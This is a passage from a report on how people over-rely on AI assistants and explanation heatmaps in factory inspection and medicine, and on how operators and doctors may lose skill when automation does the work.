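In the first study, people with the assistant spent 375 seconds of the first task looking at the chat or the manual, even though the assistant read its answers aloud. People with only the manual spent 281 seconds looking at it. In the third task, people with the assistant looked for about twice as long (276 seconds against 139).

In the second study, the eleven people who followed wrong instructions looked at the correct manual for 333 seconds during the first task, while the other seven looked at it for 289 seconds. The difference was not significant, and it does not suggest that the eleven ignored the manual. They may have used it for other steps, or read it without comparing it with the assistant's instructions. The number of wrong instructions a person followed was almost uncorrelated with the time they spent looking at either the manual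 or the chat.

Rejc did find that people with more trust looked more at the chat and less at the manual. These correlations are weak (about 0.3 in size), and the analysis appears to count each person three times, once per task, which would make the correlations look more reliable than they are.

Augmented reality may itself make people less critical, because an arrow pointing at a bolt looks more like a fact about the bolt than a sentence in a chat window does. *From Following to Understanding* (2025) describes interviews with 16 people who had followed instructions laid over a real task. All of them said they were generally sceptical of language models such as ChatGPT, but they did not apply this scepticism to the overlaid instructions, which some described as part of the task.

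### Circuit boards at Siemens

Quality inspectors make quicker decisions, because they only accept or reject parts. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice on this job with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, who averaged almost 14 years of experience.

Each worker judged photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with a limit of about ten seconds per board. An AI system gave every board a score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 meant a likely defect. About half of the workers saw only the score. The others also saw a heatmap, which coloured the area of the picture that the software identified as abnormal. The workers knew the AI could make mistakes, but not how often.

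People who saw heatmaps found 93 per cent of the defects, against 82 per cent for those who saw only the score, and were just as fast. They also rejected 96.9 per cent of the AI's wrong verdicts, against 86.4 per cent for the score-only group, so explanations did help people reject wrong advice in this factory.

The AI was rarely wrong, though. Its published accuracy implies two missed defects and three false alarms, so the comparison rests on five pictures. Calculating the average number of mistakes per worker shows where most of the benefit came from:

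| Average per worker | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI verdicts accepted (out of 5) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Correct AI verdicts rejected (out of 195) | 12.7 | 2.7 |

The bigger problem was workers who rejected good advice. People who saw only the AI's score would have done better by following it, since the AI alone would have found 93 per cent of the defects. A heatmap lets a worker check the marked spot and see that a component is missing.

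The experiment did not measure cognitive load. Its defect rate, one board in seven, was also much higher than on a normal shift. When defects are rarer, inspectors may well stop looking closely, and the defects the AI misses would be harder to catch.

### When the explanation misleads

Senoner and colleagues ran the same comparison with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The AI was again wrong on five images, this time one in ten. Radiologists with heatmaps rejected 50.8 per cent of the wrong verdicts, compared with 57.7 per cent for those without. Heatmaps still improved overall accuracy, because radiologists who had them followed correct advice more often.

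Perhaps a heatmap helps people reject wrong advice only if they can tell at a glance whether the marked area is faulty. A missing component is obvious to an experienced worker, but a faint shadow on a lung is ambiguous, and a coloured patch over it may make it look more suspicious.

A highlight in the wrong place can do more harm than no highlight. Two experiments showed this by simulating quality control in a chocolate factory, with 30 people in each looking for a faulty bar in a tray of 81. The AI's advice was scripted, and 30 per cent of it was wrong or had a misleading highlight. In the second and harder experiment, correct highlights cut the error rate from 33 to 2 per cent. But when the AI rightly reported a fault and highlighted a sound bar, errors rose from 29 to 54 per cent. Eye tracking in the first experiment showed that people spent less time searching the rest of the tray when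 a highlight was misplaced. Many found nothing wrong at the marked spot and concluded that the whole tray was fine.

Highlights still halved the total number of errors in the second experiment, because most of the highlights were correct. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of such highlights, found that they can help, but quite often have no effect or make people perform worse.

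There is less evidence from working production lines. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes an inspection cell at a factory of the appliance maker Silverline that cut the time for each quality check from 82 to 61 seconds. The AI judged defects with about 85 per cent accuracy, and most of its mistakes were false alarms on white cooker hoods. Some operators felt less engaged when robots took over part of the task, and they were cautious about leaving quality decisions to the AI, which seems sensible at that accuracy. After enough false alarms about white hoods, an operator may start dismissing correct alarms too.

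*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) tested fault warnings with and without explanations on operators at a car factory. Apak writes that the unexplained warnings took more effort to understand. This is plausible, but the study is very weak evidence for it because only three operators took part and the paper gives no workload scores.

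### Why a better assistant gets fewer checks

People who skip a check are not necessarily careless. Suppose an operator needs 10 minutes to find a procedure in the manuals. Asking the assistant takes 1 minute. Checking its answer takes another 3 and catches every error, after which she has to do the manual search anyway. An error that she doesn't notice costs 60 minutes. (All of these numbers are invented for illustration.)

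If *p* is the share of answers that are wrong, the average time per question is:

- with checking: 1 + 3 + 10*p*
- without checking: 1 + 60*p*

Subtracting these from the 10 minutes of a manual search gives the time saved:

| Wrong answers | Saved with checking | Saved without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| 6% | 5.4 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| 2% | 5.8 minutes | 7.8 minutes |

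Checking the assistant's answers and trusting them take the operator the same time on average when 6 per cent of the answers are wrong. Above that rate she should check, and below it she saves time by trusting the assistant. Once the assistant is accurate enough, it therefore makes sense to stop checking, and the rare error goes through. If the error rate is 10 per cent, the assistant makes ten mistakes in 100 answers, and the operator catches them all because she checks. If the rate is 2 per cent, it makes only two, but both reach the machine because she doesn't check.

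For comparison, about 7 per cent of answers were wrong in the Sapienza assembly test, and at least 3.75 per cent at Bosch. With the costs above, the Sapienza assistant's answers would only just be worth checking, and the Bosch assistant's perhaps not.

The break-even error rate depends heavily on how long a check takes and how much time an unnoticed error wastes. If an unnoticed error damages the machine and takes 600 minutes to put right, checking saves time on average whenever more than about 0.5 per cent of answers are wrong. This calculation should not be used for errors that could injure somebody.

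It also matters who loses the time when an answer is wrong. If the operator herself loses only 15 of the 60 minutes, because the next shift deals with the rest, skipping the check saves her time unless more than 60 per cent of the answers are wrong. The company loses all 60 minutes, so it would want her to check once more than 6 per cent are wrong.

Checking is also less useful to people who are bad at it. For a beginner who catches only half the errors, the break-even point rises from 6 to 12 per cent, although beginners are the most likely to need the check.

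Cognitive load, which the calculation leaves out, probably makes checking even rarer. Rejc cites earlier research in which people short of time or attention judged AI advice less critically, and an operator facing a stopped line and three alarms is short of both.

### Showing the sources

Many factory assistants display the passages behind an answer, which should make checking quicker. If checking took 1 minute instead of 3, the break-even error rate in the example would fall from 6 to 2 per cent, so checking would make sense even with much more accurate assistants.

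Showing operators the source may not stop them from following wrong instructions. In the second Vienna study, 11 of 18 people followed a wrong instruction even though the correct page was already next to the chat. The sources can also be wrong. In Rossi's tests on ship manuals, the retrieved passages often did not include the right procedure.

Knowing more about the task seems to help people when the AI is wrong. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for visual defects in video games. Wrong AI descriptions made them less accurate, but less so if they also had detailed information about what to look for. For factory inspectors, this information might be an illustrated sheet of typical defects. Reading it adds load at first, but they would soon know it by heart.

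### Stating how confident the assistant is

A confidence figure could help the operator decide which answers to check. Suppose 6 per cent of answers are wrong. Of every 100 answers, the assistant marks 80 as confident, of which 1 per cent are wrong, and 20 as doubtful, of which 26 per cent are wrong. If the operator checks only the doubtful answers, she saves 7.4 minutes per question on average, compared with 5.4 if she checks every answer or none. She also makes only a fifth as many checks as checking every answer would take.

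Showing confidence figures works only if the figures are accurate. Rejc summarizes earlier research that found people generally rely more on an AI when it displays high confidence, and that telling them its accuracy can increase reliance even when the accuracy is fairly low. A wrong answer shown with high confidence would then be harder to reject than one shown without a figure.

Warning operators that the assistant is unsure doesn't enable them to work out the right answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that included 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers made them much more accurate on the questions it had answered correctly, but did not significantly help with those it had got wrong. An operator who receives a doubtful answer may therefore need a colleague's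 help more than a second suggestion from the assistant.

### Deciding first

Another remedy is to hide the advice until the operator has made her own judgement. Rejc cites research suggesting that this makes people weigh AI advice more deliberately, and that showing the advice straight away can increase over-reliance.

The drawback is that the operator has to do the intrinsic part of the work herself. In the example, she would spend 10 minutes on the manual search and 1 minute asking the assistant, so the task would take longer than without it. She would get a second opinion and stay in practice, but her load would not fall. That may be worthwhile for a rare decision with serious consequences. It would also suit judging circuit boards, where a worker at Siemens took about five seconds per verdict. It makes much less sense for looking up an error code on a stopped filling line.

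### Making it easy to say no

Whether people check an assistant's advice depends partly on what they gain or lose by checking, which employers can change. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 people, a reward scheme designed to discourage over-reliance reduced it significantly. But badly designed rewards can distort behaviour and make decisions worse, according to the paper. For example, a bonus for every mistake found in the assistant's advice might lead operators to dispute good advice.

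Giving reviewers extra duties can also make them check less carefully. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. When they had to correct any errors they flagged, they engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. The rule presumably made rejecting a suggestion more work than accepting it.

Factories could easily make the same mistake. If an operator can accept a recommendation with one tap but has to fill in a form to refuse it, she will refuse less often, especially under time pressure. A single "this is wrong" button adds almost no load, and a specialist can write the explanation later. At Bosch, users flag doubtful answers and experts examine them.

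### What EU law asks

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply these systems in a form that enables overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output. The law calls this tendency automation bias and applies the requirement particularly to systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output.

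The article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity. An ordinary chatbot that answers questions from a manual would probably not count. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the requirement to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

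## Whether operators lose skill when a system does the work

An operator can check an assistant's advice only if she knows the machine well enough to notice a mistake. If the assistant diagnoses faults for years, the operator may lose that knowledge, and a newcomer may never acquire it. Psychologists worried about the same effect of automatic control decades before chatbots existed.

### The operator who takes over when automation fails

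The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that this can make the operator's job harder:

1. *She stops practising.* The automatic system does the routine work, through which operators used to keep their skills.
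2. *Her skills fade.* An experienced operator brings a process to a new temperature with a few well-timed adjustments. Someone who has only watched for years may overcorrect, so that the temperature swings around the target. She then can't easily tell whether the fault or her own adjustments are causing the swings.
3. *She knows less about the current state of the plant.* Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for that.
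4. *She gets the hardest cases.* When the automatic system can't cope, something unusual has probably happened, so she needs more skill than average just when she has less.

Watching the screens doesn't keep operators ready to take over. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. The most reliable systems therefore give operators the least practice and may need the greatest investment in training.

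An AI assistant that only gives advice is less of a threat to skill, because the operator still runs the machine. She keeps practicing her manual skills but may lose the ability to diagnose problems. Bainbridge noted that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in being "intelligent".

### Two weeks without practice

Experiments support the claim that unused skills fade, at least for beginners. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (2018), Frank and Kluge trained 240 engineering students in Bochum, Germany, to start up a simulated waste-water plant. The students had three or four minutes to set valves and switch on heaters in the right order, waiting for tanks to fill and warm up in between. Their score was the amount of purified gas they produced.

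Each student had two hours of initial training and had to start up the plant without the manual at the end. Two weeks later, they tried again without help. A week after the training, three quarters of them had a refresher of about 30 minutes, in one of three forms:

- *practice*, with four start-ups using the manual
- *a test*, with a single start-up on which, they were told, a small town's water supply depended
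- *exercises on a computer*, such as putting the steps in order, without running the plant

The researchers repeated the experiment with three versions of the procedure, using 80 new students each time. These are the average amounts of gas in litres:

| Procedure | No refresher, after training | No refresher, two weeks later | Practice, two weeks later | Test, two weeks later | Exercises, two weeks later |
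|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same 13 steps | 337 | 83 | 207 | 135 | 113 |
| Final steps depend on a temperature | 396 | 19 | 106 | 160 | 1 |
| Two sequences at once | 490 | 44 | 294 | 159 | 157 |

Students without a refresher lost 75 to 95 per cent of their output in two weeks. These figures exaggerate how much they forgot, because they compare each student's best of several attempts after training with their first attempt after the gap. A student who was slow or forgot one early step could also run out of time and produce nothing.

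Mistakes are a fairer measure. Without a refresher, students made 11 to 27 per cent of the possible mistakes after training and 53 to 67 per cent two weeks later. With practice, they made 26 to 35 per cent at the end.

Across all three experiments, students made fewer mistakes after practice than after the test (p = 0.001), perhaps because practice involved four start-ups instead of one. They made about as many mistakes after the computer exercises as after the test, but in the second experiment the students who had done the exercises produced almost no gas. Practice did not fully restore the skill either, as the practice group's output in that experiment still fell from 378 to 106 litres.

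Frank and Kluge draw on a theory that unused skills become harder to recall but are not lost. If the theory is right, relearning a skill should take much less time than learning it did, and half an hour of practice did recover part of what people had learned in two hours.

Two hours of training is very little, and the researchers expect more experience to slow the loss of skill but not prevent it. They point out that time spent on the task matters more than years in the job. On that view, an operator who has watched a plant run itself for ten years may be less experienced than her record suggests.

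Failures are also stressful, and managers may be watching. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, tested the effect of stress on 76 students using the same simulator. Two weeks after training, before attempting the procedure, some of them had to give a mock job interview and count backwards in steps of 17 in front of a camera and two unfriendly people in white coats. Stress did not reduce their output, but they did worse at a second task, reporting the level of one tank every 50 seconds. An operator under pressure may therefore complete the procedure but miss what is happening elsewhere in the plant. Students without a refresher again did worse than those who had one.

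### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known field evidence that AI erodes skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The software was then on for some days and off for others, in random order. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before and after the software was introduced.

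Before the doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With the software on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, still below the doctors' original rate.

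Several details make it doubtful that the doctors had lost skill:

- The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change.
- The drop was much larger among the five women (from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent) than among the 14 men (from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent). The women had started with an unusually high rate, and unusually high results tend to fall back towards the average anyway.
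- The patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more people from their waiting lists instead.
- The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

In Science Media Centre Spain's expert reactions, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that workload might explain the drop, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. But the extra examinations partly filled time freed by the suspended screening programme, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. Osmani also doubted that people with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

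The change of habit is the more convincing explanation, because the doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI and so had plenty of practice. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark a spot and looked less actively when it was off. In their reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for better trials.

### The Norwegian test

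Newer evidence comes from a trial in Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
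|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while using the software. Some of that gain remained afterwards, but most of what remained disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. Neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before.

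Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. A few of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, too few to detect a modest change.

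*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) explains what a proper test would compare:

skill effect = unaided performance after using AI − unaided performance at the same date if the person had never used AI

A negative result means deskilling. The Polish study compared detection rates from two different dates, so its estimate of AI's effect includes anything else that changed in between. If new patients alone would have lowered the rate from 28.4 to 25 per cent (the 25 is invented), the loss due to AI would be 2.6 points instead of 6. Estimating the true figure requires a comparison group that continues without AI.

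### What this says about machine operators

Very little direct evidence exists on industrial operators. Nobody seems to have measured how well operators diagnose faults alone before and after months of using an AI assistant. As evidence that AI in general erodes skill, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists one contested field study (the Polish one), a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings. It also notes that research on earlier technologies mostly points the other way. The evidence from factories so far is mainly opinion, such as the worry among Whirlpool's testers that operators would become passive.

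The Polish result doesn't transfer directly to machine operators. A doctor searching for adenomas does the same visual task many times a day, while an operator may see a particular fault once a year. The operator would lose skill through lack of practice, which the Polish study did not test. Operators also get better feedback, because the machine usually stays broken if they pick the wrong cause, whereas a doctor rarely learns that she missed an adenoma. The nearest industrial equivalent is visual inspection, like the circuit-board checks at Siemens, where an inspector might also start waiting for the heatmap.

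### The case that assistants build skill

Training with an assistant may also build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so other differences between them could explain this. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pools randomised trials, found a clear benefit while the software was on, but none of the trials tested the trainees without it afterwards.

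The consultancy Deloitte argues that AI can help less experienced factory technicians develop skills, but this is a prediction. The vocational students who steered a harvester crane faster with boom-tip control did so while the system was on, so the result doesn't show how well they would steer without it.

Some skills are no longer worth keeping. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people who hand a task to a reliable tool can attend to other things, as they did with calculators and autopilots, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool is unavailable or wrong.

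Whether an operator still needs a skill depends on what happens when the system fails. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically if that is simple and cheap. An injection moulding machine can usually stand still until a specialist arrives, so its operator doesn't need to remember how to do some rare repairs. A chemical reactor may overheat in the meantime, and an aircraft can't stop in the air, so their operators still need the skills to handle a failure.

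Less strain can also free operators to think. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which pilots planned further ahead with an autopilot during an aircraft emergency, apparently because they no longer had to steer. In abnormal weather, however, they planned less with the autopilot on, presumably because it was dealing with the weather for them. Likewise, a novice at a moulding machine who doesn't have to look up an alarm code could use the time to work out why the mould is cold, but only if the assistant leaves that to her.

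### How removing load can remove learning

Suppose a moulding machine produces incomplete parts. Without help, the operator considers low pressure, cold plastic and a cold mould, checks the readings and finds that the mould is cold. This teaches her to tell these causes apart. If an assistant tells her to raise the mould temperature, the parts come out right, but she has learned only one remedy. The next time parts are incomplete, the cause may be low pressure, and she will have had no practice in distinguishing it from a cold mould.

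Even a good display can limit how much operators learn. Memory research shows that people remember information better the more they think about its meaning, so Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn from displays so clear that they hardly had to think. An assistant that finds the right page of the manual removes mostly extraneous load, while one that names the cause of a fault also removes the reasoning.

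Experiments with language models support this, although the participants were not machine operators. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Engineer's Codex, in *The truth about AI and skill retention*, reports that those who used AI scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards. They did not finish the task significantly faster (about 19.5 minutes, against 23 without AI).

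Researchers from Oxford, MIT, UCLA and Carnegie Mellon found that after only about ten minutes of using AI, people gave up more often and did worse once it was taken away, according to the technology site heise online. The effect appeared in people who had asked for complete solutions, which 61 per cent preferred, but not in those who had asked for help or explanations. The Decoder, in *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine*, reports one proposed reason, that AI changes people's sense of how hard a task should feel. If so, an operator used to quick answers might find an ordinary diagnosis exhausting.

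The way people use an assistant can be changed. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners who got feedback on how much thinking they were handing over to a language model did nearly as well on an unaided test as people who had worked without AI. Having trainees decide before they see the assistant's advice may reduce over-reliance and could also help them learn.

### What practice without the assistant costs

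Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI switched off, and recording separately how well people do with and without it. These manual periods are easy to arrange but mainly exercise routine work, because a rare fault is unlikely to occur during them.

Operators need a simulator to practise handling rare faults. According to Bainbridge, a simple one is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and precise reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also have to practise general ways of diagnosing faults.

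If operators needed half an hour of refresher training on each procedure every two weeks, as the Bochum students might have, one procedure would take 13 hours a year and ten would take 130, more than three working weeks. Experienced operators would probably need far less. In *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, Ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone note that refresher training is expensive and sometimes unnecessary. They tried out ways to measure when controllers' skills decline, so that each person could train only when needed.

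Cheaper refreshers may be enough for some people. A review by researchers in Bochum and Bonn found that even watching a video can bring a skill back, though less experienced staff benefit more from hands-on practice, Ruhr University Bochum reports. Aviation and shipping have established refresher training, but *What should I do now?* finds no comparable standard in the chemical industry. It describes two trials of short refreshers in that industry, one in virtual reality with 24 trainee technicians, and both showed some promise against skill loss.

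Practising on the real machine also reduces output. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a company that keeps a worker in practice as a backup for its AI. Her results are worse than the AI's, but she builds skill by doing the work. As the AI improves, the company loses more from each hour she practises, and the failures she is practising for become rarer. A manager judged on this month's output will be tempted to cancel the practice, and the loss of skill won't show until the system fails.
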